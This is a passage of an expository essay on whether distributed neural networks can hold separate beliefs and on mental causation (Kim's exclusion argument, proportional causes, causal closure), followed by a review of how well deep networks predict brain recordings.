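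Later methods were better at protecting other knowledge. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, restricts each edit to weight changes that barely affect the layer's response to a large sample of other facts. This is the same idea as subtracting the robin along a direction that the duck, the trout and the adder do not share, but on a far larger scale. In the same year, however, Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that earlier tests had been too easy, because they gave the model the correct words of the answer as it went along. When models had to produce whole answers unaided, the success rate of the methods tested fell from over 90 per cent to under 40 per cent, and a thousand successive edits did severe damage.

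So researchers can often change one fact without disturbing most others, but only some of the fact's consequences change with it. This is better than the 1990 argument suggests, but worse than deleting a node from a semantic network. The failures may mean that the model never had a separate belief about the tower, or only that the tools are crude. Dennett's story of the surgeon and the imaginary sibling in Cleveland illustrates that an inserted sentence could be just as isolated in a mind that stores sentences. If a belief needs the support of other beliefs, then an edit that changes one answer and little else has not inserted a belief, whether or not the memory is distributed.

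### From Dallas to Austin

Activations are easier to work with than weights. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. They could also alter the activations to change one piece from black to white separately from the others, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board.

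Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to Clouseau's case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model might simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. To find out, the researchers broke its activity into features, each of which may involve many neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another.

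The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". They then changed the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though this required a stronger intervention. In each case, the rest of the process continued as before, and the model named the capital of the substituted place.

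The tracing also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, operating alongside the one through Texas. This closely resembles Clouseau's position, with two grounds for one conclusion. But here it made sense to ask which ground contributed, because the researchers could estimate the influence of each route and test the one through Texas by changing it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a network with distributed coding can have separate, meaningful states that cause some outputs and not others. Such a network does not meet the conditions in the 1990 thesis, so the thesis could be true without implying anything about it. But the states found in the experiment are temporary, and they are something less than beliefs. Chalmers stresses that finding a concept in a network is not the same as finding a proposition, since *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents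 "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the belief that Dallas is in Texas, if the model has it, lies in the weights that lead from the Dallas features to the Texas features, not in a Texas feature itself, and the experiment did not remove it. Lindsey and colleagues also said that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model, but finds it misleading to say that the model has beliefs, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. This objection does not affect the point about structure. Ramsey and colleagues argued that distributed storage leaves nothing that could play the part of a belief, and researchers can test that argument even in a system that has no beliefs.

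The experiments show that distributed storage does not by itself rule out separate causes, so finding that human memory is distributed would not show that Clouseau's question has no answer. They do not show whether a human brain keeps its grounds for a conclusion as distinct as Claude 3.5 Haiku kept its representation of Texas, and nobody can yet swap one state for another in a person's head to find out. Separate beliefs may also be more likely in language models than in brains, because the models learn from sentences, in which people have already divided what they know into separate statements.

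## How a mental state can cause anything, 1989 to 2026

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The experiment appears to show a meaningful state affecting what a system does, but a sceptic can accept the result and still doubt that the model answered "Austin" because one of its states represented Texas. Features consist of activations, and at every step the activations and weights were enough to determine what came next. These numbers would have had the same effect if they had represented nothing, as would the voltages in an adding circuit. The same doubt arises about a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of water.

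### Kim's exclusion argument

From 1989 onwards the philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this doubt into an argument. Kim's target was the view, common among functionalists, that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. The argument rests on five claims, each of which is hard to give up:

1. Mental states have physical effects. The belief that there is water in the glass helps to make the arm move.
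2. Mental states are distinct from physical states. Different physical states can realize the same belief, so having the belief is not the same property as being in any one of them.
3. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. No effect has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two assassins' bullets kill a victim at the same moment.
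5. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in this way.

The third claim implies that brain activity is enough to move the arm, and the second implies that the belief is something other than that activity. The fourth and fifth rule out another sufficient cause, so the belief does not move the arm, and the first claim is false. Since the five claims cannot all be true, Kim proposed giving up the second, at least for states such as beliefs.

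The problem remains even if thoughts cause only other thoughts. If thirst makes a person think of water, something in the brain must realize that thought. Thirst can cause the thought only by causing its realizer, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

The argument applies equally to programs. In the drinks machine described earlier, S2 is the state in which one more nickel releases a Coke. If a charged capacitor realizes S2, the charge and the circuits are enough to release the Coke when the nickel arrives. S2 is not the same property as the charge, because a raised lever could realize S2 in another machine. By Kim's reasoning, S2 therefore does not cause the release.

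Suppose a neural network represents Texas whenever its activations fall within a certain range of patterns. On a given occasion it has one exact pattern, which together with the weights determines the output. Being within the range is a different property from having that exact pattern, so it too seems to play no part in causing the output. The argument is the same whether the realizer is instructions or weights. A network theorist could avoid this conclusion by identifying the thought of Texas with one exact pattern, but then the slightest change in one activation would produce a different thought.

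### Would it leave economics any causes?

Thomas Bontly, in a 2002 paper, and Ned Block, in "Do Causal Powers Drain Away?" (2003), objected that Kim's reasoning would rule out much more than mental causation. Neurons consist of molecules, and molecules of smaller particles. If beliefs cause nothing because the neurons that realize them do the causing, then neurons cause nothing either, because their molecules do. Genes would not cause diseases, and shortages would not raise prices. Block added that if physics has no lowest level, every level would lose its causal power to the one below, and nothing would cause anything.

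Kim answered the case of neurons and molecules by distinguishing properties of a whole from properties of its parts. A ten-kilogram table can crush things that none of its molecules could crush. Its weight belongs to the whole table, so it does not compete as a cause with properties of the molecules. On Kim's view, competition arises only between properties of the same thing, such as a person's belief and the state of that person's whole brain. Kim also argued that identities stop causal powers from draining down to lower levels. If a gene is a stretch of DNA, the gene and the DNA are the same cause.

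This defends the causal powers of tables more easily than those of money. Being a banknote and being a piece of printed paper are properties of the same object, so by Kim's own rule they compete as causes. Kim's solution is that having the functional property on a given occasion is just having its realizer. A banknote then has the effects that printed paper has in those circumstances, and a belief has the effects of the neural state that plays its role on that occasion.

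Beliefs do cause actions on this account, but an octopus and a person who are both in pain need not share a single property of being in pain that explains what both of them do. Functionalists wanted there to be such a property. The account also requires that a state can be defined by its causal role, which Kim thought possible for beliefs but not for the way experiences feel.

### Ensuring an effect without producing it

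Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit took their 1990 reply from computers. A computer's program ensures a certain result, although the circuits produce it, so explaining the result by the program is correct. They thought that many ordinary explanations have this form. When boiling water cracks a closed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, and the temperature only ensures that some molecule will strike it hard enough. In the same way, S2 ensures that a nickel releases a Coke, while the capacitor's charge causes the release.

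Pettit later defined the idea more exactly in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A higher-level property "programs for" an effect if its actual realizer brings about the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. Pettit regards this as a simpler answer to Kim than the difference-making theories described below.

This modest answer gives beliefs a place in explanations but leaves causal production to their physical realizers, where Kim said it belonged. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, also argued that the account can explain the independence of only some explanations in the special sciences, those that appeal to higher-level rather than higher-order properties. This limit matters for functional states because philosophers usually treat them as higher-order properties, each being the property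 of having some other property that plays a certain role.

### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo made a bolder argument in 1992. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. The triangle's being red fits the effect better, because it includes everything the effect needed without specifying the shade. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect.

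If scarlet causes the peck, red can cause it too, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo thought that, similarly, being in a particular neural state is one way of having a belief. If he is right, Kim's fourth claim is false for a mental state and its realizer, because they are not independent causes, as two assassins would be.

The example comes from animal training, but it fits digital computers well. If a circuit stores a 1 as five volts, the next gate will also accept 4.9 volts as a 1. The exact voltage is sufficient for what the gate does, but more specific than it has to be. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives a similar example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone could predict the reading from the exact positions and speeds of all the particles in the room, but the reading required only the temperature, which countless other arrangements would also have produced.

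James Woodward's interventionism gives scientists a way to test such claims. One variable causes another if changing the first from outside, in suitable circumstances, would change the second. Programmers do something like this when they debug by setting a variable to a new value and watching the output. Experimenters made this kind of change when they replaced the Texas features.

A proper intervention changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed, as when an experimenter tests a drug. But nobody can change a belief while holding fixed the entire brain state that realizes it. Rolls (2021), in *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*, recounts how Michael Baumgartner used this problem in 2009 to argue that interventionism cannot support mental causation. Woodward replied in 2015 by adjusting the requirements to allow for states that, like beliefs,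 are realized by other states. This seems reasonable, since a heating engineer who tests whether temperature affects a thermostat does not have to keep every molecule moving as before.

Christian List and Peter Menzies made the test stricter in 2009. They held that a property makes a difference to an effect if, in the possible situations most like the actual one, the effect would occur when the property is present and would not when it is absent. They showed that the facts of the case determine whether a realizer excludes the state it realizes, or the state excludes the realizer.

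### Four units and one action

A very small network is enough to compare these proposals. Four units can each be on or off, which allows 16 patterns, and a fifth unit triggers an action whenever at least three of the four are on. Four patterns have exactly three units on and one has all four on, so five patterns realize the state "at least three on". In this example, the actual pattern is 1110, where 1 means on and 0 means off.

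| Possible cause of the action | Patterns that fit it | Of these, how many trigger the action | Of the rest, how many trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern 1110 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 15 |
| Units 1, 2 and 3 on | 2 | 2 | 3 of 14 |
| At least three units on | 5 | 5 | 0 of 11 |
| At least two units on | 11 | 5 | 0 of 5 |

The exact pattern is enough to produce the action, but it includes more detail than the action needs. Having at least two units on is needed but not enough. Someone who intervened only to make sure that at least two were on could not predict whether the action would follow, because that would depend on which of the 11 possible patterns resulted. Having at least three on is both needed and enough, so it is the proportional cause.

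A property can program for an effect, in Pettit's sense, without making a difference to it. Having units 1, 2 and 3 on programs for the action because both patterns with those units on, 1110 and 1111, trigger it. But the action can also happen without that property, since 1101 triggers it too. Having at least three units on does make a difference, because the action happens only when this property is present, and always happens when it is.

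List and Menzies's test gives the same result. The nearest alternatives to 1110 can be taken as the patterns that differ from it in a single unit: 0110, 1010, 1100 and 1111. The last of these still triggers the action, so the action does not depend on the exact pattern. The other three are the nearest patterns in which the state is absent, and none of them triggers the action. The state, rather than its realizer, therefore makes the difference here, which is the reverse of what Kim's argument would lead one to expect.

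The result changes if the fourth unit is stuck off, because only 1110 can then trigger the action. The state "at least three on" and the pattern 1110 now both make a difference, and neither excludes the other. If someone instead rewires the network so that 1110 triggers the action but all other patterns, including 1111, do not, only the pattern makes a difference.

Which explanation works also depends on the effect one wants to explain. Suppose that the four units, when on, add 1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons to the force of the action. The five patterns then produce forces of 6 newtons (1110), 7 (1101), 8 (1011), 9 (0111) and 10 (1111). The state explains why there was an action, but only the pattern explains why its force was 6 newtons and not 7. Similarly, a belief about water may explain why someone reached for a glass but not the exact path of the hand.

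Hoel puts numbers on such comparisons. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect given the alternatives, which Hoel treats as equally likely. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a score of at most 1. Hoel averages over everything a system does, but a single case shows the idea. For the action, the pattern 1110 has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 1 − 4/15, so it scores about 0.73, while the state scores 1. For a force of exactly 6 newtons, the pattern scores 1 and the state scores 0.2, because only one of the state's five patterns produces that force.

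### What is left of the exclusion principle

These replies show that Kim's fourth claim is false if causing something means making a difference to it. Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, suggests why the claim seemed plausible. Scientists usually represent causes by equations in which one set of variables determines each effect. When two separate laws determine the same effect, they may conflict. For example, if one law sets *Y* equal to *X*² and another sets it to −*Z*² − 1, no real numbers satisfy both. Miao thinks that people dislike models with two such laws partly because the laws may conflict and partly because the models are harder to work with, but that neither reason justifies ruling out all such models.

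A law about a state and a law about its realizer can never imply opposite outcomes, because the realizer guarantees the state. In the four-unit network, for example, the pattern 1110 guarantees that at least three units are on. Two assassins are different, because either could have missed.

Kim could answer that making a difference is not enough. In later work Kim held that real causes produce their effects, and that only the particular units that are on produce anything here. But ordinary science does not seem to require causes to be productive in this sense. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000 that a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by removing a molecular obstacle, which lets energy already stored in the muscle power the contraction. If a cause must pass something on to its effect, then even nerve signals do not cause arms to move. This seems a good reason to reject Kim's demand,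 though someone who feels that production is what matters in human action will still think that beliefs have been given no part in producing it.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell draws a similar distinction in *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter. He separates "production causes", such as one neuron's activity driving another's, from "dependence causes", such as the connections that determine how the second neuron responds. Neurons that receive a pattern respond to some differences in it and ignore others, so they group many patterns together, much as the triggering unit treats five patterns alike. Mitchell concludes that patterns have their effects because of what they mean.

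In one of the article's examples, a tone first signals a reward and later a punishment. The auditory cortex can respond to the tone the same way both times, while the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, responds differently to that activity. Experience has changed what the tone means to the animal. But Mitchell also says that a pattern's meaning consists of its effects in the system. If so, using the meaning to explain the effects is nearly circular, though it does direct attention to the connections and how the animal acquired them.

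The philosopher Aliya Rumana is more cautious in the same discussion. She thinks it can be misleading to count both a neuron's connections and its activity as causes, because the connections make possible a response that the activity then brings about. She also notes that scientists can rarely alter connections precisely enough to test them directly, so they mostly learn what neurons respond to by changing an animal's task.

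### Does software act on hardware?

The physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel reject Kim's third claim, that physical causes are always sufficient. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), they argue that programs act downwards on electrons. One of their examples is Bubblesort, an algorithm that compares neighbouring items in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Given 3, 1, 2, it swaps the 3 with the 1 and then with the 2, which leaves 1, 2, 3. Reversing the comparison makes the computer sort in the opposite order and sends electrons through different transistors. The hardware is the same both times, so Ellis and Drossel conclude that the algorithm made the difference.

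They trace the effect down to a single transistor. Current flows through it only if the voltage on its gate is above a threshold. The running program determines how that voltage changes, and the voltage alters the forces on the electrons, so the electrons' earlier state does not settle what they will do. In another example, a customer's agreement with a bank limits what a cash machine will pay out, so an abstract agreement controls currents in the machine. They conclude that physics is causally complete only in combination with its logical, social and engineering context.

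Their examples show that the electrons in one transistor are not a closed system. But they don't show that physical causes are insufficient, because the gate voltage comes from other circuits and the bank's records are physical too. Ellis and Drossel report that an anonymous referee raised this objection, writing that every input to the computer has a physical counterpart that could be the cause. They agree that the counterpart exists but reply that the logic drives the physical process, since changing the algorithm changes the currents. But nobody can change the algorithm in a computer without changing what is physically stored in its memory, so this test cannot show whether the logic or the physical state is the cause.

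Some of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "program". A stored program is a physical part of the machine, and Kim would not object to the claim that it affects the processor. "Program" can also mean an abstract algorithm, such as bubblesort, that many stored programs in different languages have in common. The algorithm can make a difference, in List and Menzies's sense, to the order of a list without pushing on any electrons.

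Ellis and Drossel also answer Kim directly, saying that the exclusion argument leaves out how the physical state came to realize the higher-level one. No law of physics makes Bubblesort likely to appear in a circuit; it is there because somebody wanted a sorted list. This is true, and it explains why the circuits are arranged as they are, but Kim asked what the higher-level state contributes once they are arranged that way.

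The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks that the levels of a computer or a brain are descriptions of one process. On this view, causes operate within each level but not between levels, so nothing acts downwards. When a program adds *a* to *b*, the control unit copies both numbers from memory, the arithmetic unit adds them and the control unit copies the result back. Within the arithmetic unit, logic gates change state. The program's step consists of these operations, so it happens at the same time as them rather than before them.

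Rolls describes memory in the same way. In the rat, about 300,000 neurons in one part of the hippocampus can store roughly 10,000 memories. When a place reminds the animal of an event, a few neurons start firing and activate others through synapses that learning has strengthened, until the whole pattern returns. One pattern of firing causes the next at the level of neurons, and a cue causes the animal to remember at the mental level. Rolls denies that the firing causes the remembering, or the reverse, because neither comes before the other.

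In *Mind Causality*, a second paper from 2021, Rolls applies this to laws about whole networks. A network can store about 36,000 memories if each neuron receives 12,000 modifiable connections from others in the network and about 2 per cent of the neurons are active in each memory. When a simulation exceeds its limit, recall becomes very poor, although no line of its code uses the limit to make the neurons fail. The neurons only respond to one another, and the law describes the result. This is a convincing objection to the idea that laws about whole networks control the neurons in them.

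Rolls's positive account is less secure. Rolls admits that interventions alone would not rule out mental events as causes of brain events, and so adds the requirement that a cause and its effect belong to the same level. But adding this requirement assumes what Rolls needs to show. The argument from timing is better, although it excludes only causation between a mental state and the brain state that realizes it. It leaves open that a decision to reach for a glass causes the muscles to contract, since the decision comes first. Rolls can say that the decision causes the reaching while the neurons cause the contraction, but then the mind never causes the body's movements as physically described.

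Rolls also holds that explanations in terms of neurons are sometimes more accurate, because people invent reasons for what they do. Researchers studied patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, and showed a picture of a burning house to the hemisphere without speech. The patients preferred another house, but said that it had extra features or that they had no particular reason. This shows that people can be wrong about which mental state caused their choice. A mental state may still have caused it, since the most natural explanation is that part of the brain had registered the fire.

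### A test for self-contained levels

In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas, Geiger and colleagues propose a mathematical test for whether one level of description of a process can stand by itself. They start from the command *c* = *a* + *b*, where *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b* but on nothing else about the transistors that store them. They call a level causally closed if it is self-contained in this way, and describe any such level as software-like.

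Let *X* be a detailed description of a system over time and *Z* a simpler description derived from it. One can sort the past histories of *Z* into groups that lead to the same predictions about *Z*'s future. One can also sort the more detailed histories of *X* by what they predict about *Z*. The simpler level is causally closed if the two groupings match, because every detail that matters to its future is then visible at its own level. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction:

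*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation holds when learning the details would not help someone who already knows the history of *Z* predict its future.

One of their examples is a gas in a box with two chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, may move to the other chamber. Suppose there are four molecules, three of them on the left, and the chosen molecule always moves. The number on the left then falls to two with a probability of 3/4 or rises to four with a probability of 1/4. These probabilities are the same whichever three molecules are on the left, so the number is causally closed.

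Suppose molecule 1 is stuck in place. If it is among the three on the left, the number falls to two with probability 2/4. If it is the one on the right, the probability is 3/4. Someone who knows only that three molecules are on the left can no longer make the best prediction, so the level is not closed. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), a follow-up from Rosas, traces self-contained levels to symmetries. In the original box, swapping any two molecules does not affect how the number changes, but the stuck molecule breaks that symmetry.

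The most important example for the network analogy is a Hopfield network, which stores memories as patterns spread over all its connections. Rosas and colleagues describe its state by its overlap with each stored pattern, which is the average of the products of corresponding activations. Suppose a four-unit network stores the patterns (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, −1), and its current state is (+1, +1, +1, −1). Its overlap with the first pattern is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and its overlap with the second is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The state (+1, +1, −1, +1) has the same two overlaps.

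Because of how the network stores its memories, each unit's total input depends only on these overlaps. In both states, units 1 and 2 receive an input of 1 and units 3 and 4 receive 0, so the probabilities for what happens next are the same. Recall is causally closed at the level of overlaps, even though every connection helps to store both memories. Distributed storage is therefore compatible with a self-contained higher level.

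By this test, even a gas in a box runs something like software, although it has no stored instructions and represents nothing. Rosas and colleagues deliberately treat causal closure as sufficient for software to see what follows. Determining whether the brain runs a program in Piccinini's stricter sense requires further evidence. The test is also hard to apply to data from large systems, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can simply run it on a whole brain.

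Hoel objects that it finds levels that are valid descriptions but may contribute nothing as causes. For example, a system might have eight states in two groups of four. If each state leads at random to any state in its own group, knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one, and Hoel's score is higher for the groups than for the individual states. If each state leads only to itself, the groups are still a consistent description, but each state already has its own unique effect. The groups then score no higher than the individual states, and Hoel concludes that the groups add nothing.

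Hoel argues that higher levels can add causal power without taking any from lower ones, because grouping states can remove uncertainty about what causes what. This avoids Kim's conclusion that only the lowest level has causal power. But the result depends on how one describes the effect. In the four-unit network, the state scored higher than the pattern when the effect was described as the action, but lower when it was described as an exact force. It seems better to treat such scores as measures of how well a cause fits an effect than as shares of a fixed amount of causal work.

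Causal closure is valuable for a mind even if it is only a valid description. *Emergence* (2025), a review of research across several sciences, summarizes it as the ability to control a system at the large scale without knowing anything about the lower level. If beliefs and intentions form a large-scale level of this kind, people can change what others do by telling them things, without knowing about neurons.

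### Levels by design and levels by learning

Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. They build circuits that ignore small differences in voltage, hide each module's internal workings from the rest of the system, and specify exactly what may pass in and out. A Java program can run on many kinds of processor because the Java virtual machine, a layer of software between the program and the processor, follows a published specification. When a programmer says that a variable's value caused an output, the value usually is the proportional cause, because the system was designed to make the other details irrelevant.

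Nobody designs the states inside a trained network to form a self-contained higher level. Training adjusts weights until the outputs are good enough, and it produces such a level only if one happens to help. Suppose the unit that triggers the action learned its four weights, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7, instead of receiving them from a designer. It triggers the action when its total input is at least 2.6. The weakest group of three, 1101, gives 0.9 + 1.1 + 0.7 = 2.7, and the strongest pair gives 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3. The action still occurs exactly when at least three units are on, although nobody wrote that rule and the weights are unequal.

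With a threshold of 2.75, the pattern 1101 no longer triggers the action, but the other four patterns do. The rule "at least three on" now has one exception, which only the weights explain. If 1101 never occurred during training, nothing would have corrected the exception. Smolensky had this kind of case in mind when he said that rules only approximate what networks do. Observing the network's ordinary behaviour might not reveal its threshold. To identify it, researchers have to change the network's internal states and compare the results with those of a simpler model, a method known as causal abstraction.

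The software analogy therefore makes mental causation look easier than it may be, because it relies on a separation of levels that engineers built into computers. Brains were not engineered, but they may have developed a similar separation for other reasons. Rosas and colleagues note that an organism can warm a glass of water far more easily than it can alter the motion of one molecule, so living things may depend on levels that they can control without attending to details. Neurons are also noisy, so a brain could hardly repeat an action if every small difference between patterns of activity changed what it did.

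## Deep networks compared with brains, 2014 to 2026

If the brain works like a trained network, a network that learns a task brains perform may represent the world in a similar way. Since 2014 neuroscientists have tested this idea by comparing activations in deep networks (those with many layers of hidden units) with recordings of brain activity in animals and people. The results bear most directly on the biological reading of the network analogy. They also matter to functionalists, because a network on silicon chips that shared part of a brain's organization would be an actual example of the same organization in two materials.

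### Fitting a network to a brain

Researchers compare networks with brains indirectly, because nobody expects a particular unit to correspond to a particular neuron. They show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and record the neurons' firing and the units' activations. For each neuron, they use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of activations that best matches its firing, then use the same weights to predict its response to the remaining pictures.

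Suppose that a neuron fires 20 times a second when a monkey sees a photograph of a bear and 5 times a second when it sees a car. Suppose also that one of the network's units has an activation of 1 for the bears and 0 for the cars. The fitted formula is then:

*predicted rate* = 5 + 15 × *activation*

If the formula also works for new photographs of bears and cars, the network gets a high score. Real studies combine many units and use far more varied pictures.

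Even a perfect model would make some errors, because neurons are noisy. A neuron may fire 18 spikes a second at one showing of the same bear and 22 at the next. Researchers therefore use repeated measurements to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach, and report a network's score as a fraction of it.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) published the best-known early study, *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from two macaque monkeys, at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects, and at 128 sites in V4, which provides most of IT's cortical input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed objects such as animals, chairs and faces in many positions against unrelated backgrounds.

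Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of networks on the same images. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories were usually better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks optimized for accuracy. They then built a more accurate network, without using any neural recordings, and its last layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer before it was the best at predicting V4, with 51.7 per cent. This is impressive because the training rewarded only correct final output, not resemblance to V4.

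Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people's language areas. In the first set, people read passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen. In the second, people read sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In the third, people listened to five-minute stories in a scanner. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reached almost 100 per cent of the noise ceiling for both sets of reading data but only 32 per cent for the stories. Models that predicted the next word in a text better also tended to predict the brain recordings better, with an average correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks showed no such correlation.

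The score of "almost 100 per cent" is relative to a low ceiling, which for the passages was a correlation of 0.32 between predicted and measured activity. A model that reaches this ceiling accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the raw recordings from the language areas (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and the rest counts as noise. Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights scored well above chance once the researchers had fitted the formula. So part of a high score may come from a network's architecture and the fitting procedure rather than from anything the network has learned.

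### Do better networks still predict brains better?

Building more accurate networks no longer works well as a way to improve models of the brain, although the 2014 result suggested that it would be enough. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Scores for matching the recordings rose as networks trained on more images with more computing power, then levelled off for every kind of recording. Making the networks larger helped less than training them on more images.

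With the standard linear formula, the noise-corrected correlations ranged from 0.80 for electrodes in monkey visual cortex to about 0.25 for one set of recordings from electrodes on people's scalps. Squaring 0.80 gives about 64 per cent of the explainable variance, which is higher than the 2014 figures, though the monkeys, images and exact measure were different.

Gokce and colleagues found two ways to raise scores further. Training the networks partly on brain recordings helped a little. For one network, the average correlation rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Using more brain recordings to fit the formula had the largest effect of anything they tried, but this improves the mapping between network and brain without making the network itself more like a brain.

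Other researchers think that the most accurate networks have become worse models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour. The best scores for IT rose until networks correctly classified about 70 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that point the networks explained about half the variance in IT, and more accurate ones explained less. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second set of IT recordings. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that was better than people at the task, predicted the responses of those neurons no better than a network from 2019.

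Gokce and colleagues found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, perhaps partly because the first group averaged over many brain areas and kinds of recording, while the second looked at IT and followed the best network at each level of accuracy. Both results count against the hope that more accurate networks will automatically be better models of the brain.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger networks kept becoming more like people in how they classified objects, even after their neural scores had levelled off. But networks can give the same answers as people for different reasons. Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that helped to identify an object, and compared the marked parts with those that most affected a network's decision.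 The best network captured about half the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched those choices less well, because they relied more on features such as background textures and watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues then trained networks to classify photographs by using the parts that people had marked, and the networks became better at predicting IT. The experiment is informative because it changed what the networks relied on, instead of comparing networks that differ in dozens of ways. It also suggests that the plateau comes from how engineers train deep networks rather than from a limit on what they can do.

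### Prediction without a shared mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good predictions do not show that two systems work in the same way. They borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which a digital clock can perfectly predict the position of a mechanical clock's hands, although one contains a quartz crystal and the other springs and gears.

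The bear and car example shows how this could happen in the brain. Suppose the neuron responds to the bear's shape, while the network's unit responds to fur. In photographs, things with a bear's shape nearly always have fur, so the formula would keep working no matter how many new photographs the researchers tried. But if they used a line drawing of a bear, the neuron would still fire 20 times a second, while the unit's activation would be 0 and the formula would predict 5.

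Bowers and colleagues therefore distinguish prediction-based experiments, which average over a large and varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one property to find out what a system responds to. They complain that Brain-Score discards controls even when its data include them. For example, one of its source studies tested people and networks separately on photographs, line drawings and other altered images, but Brain-Score averages the results across all these conditions. They conclude that deep networks explain "almost no results from psychological research".

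Controlled experiments have found large differences between networks and people. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always said "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually labelled the image "elephant". In 2020 Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Bowers added a single coloured pixel to training photographs, whose position depended on the object's category. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and often failed without it, even though the objects were still visible.

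When Bowers and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2023, the journal printed replies alongside it. Schrimpf and several co-authors objected that the critics had offered no better model and had avoided public benchmarks. The objection is fair when choosing which model to use for now, but the best available model of vision could still work quite differently from the brain.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that some claims about deep networks were exaggerated, but pointed out that the networks' limitations often disappear within a few years. The preference for texture is an example. ViT-22B, a very large Google network from 2023, went by shape in about 87 per cent of images like the cat with an elephant's skin, compared with about 96 per cent for people. Wichmann and colleagues also argued that a model of vision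 should explain experimental results and make predictions from actual images, which most psychological models cannot do.

In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accepted the criticism and thought the problem was getting worse as networks grew, but they proposed changing how networks learn rather than abandoning them. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) also recommended keeping deep learning and giving networks tasks closer to those vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene and preparing to act in it.

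None of these replies supports the inference from good prediction to shared mechanism, and the critics are right to reject it. But their experiments mostly show that particular networks learned the wrong features from particular photographs. A network can learn to rely on shape instead, so these results do not show that brains are unlike networks in general.

### As close as two brains

A noise ceiling indicates how far a model is from perfect prediction, but even another monkey's brain would not predict a monkey's neurons perfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, proposed using the differences between individuals as the standard. A network passes if it differs from the brains in a study no more than those brains differ from one another, and its behaviour is indistinguishable from the subjects'.

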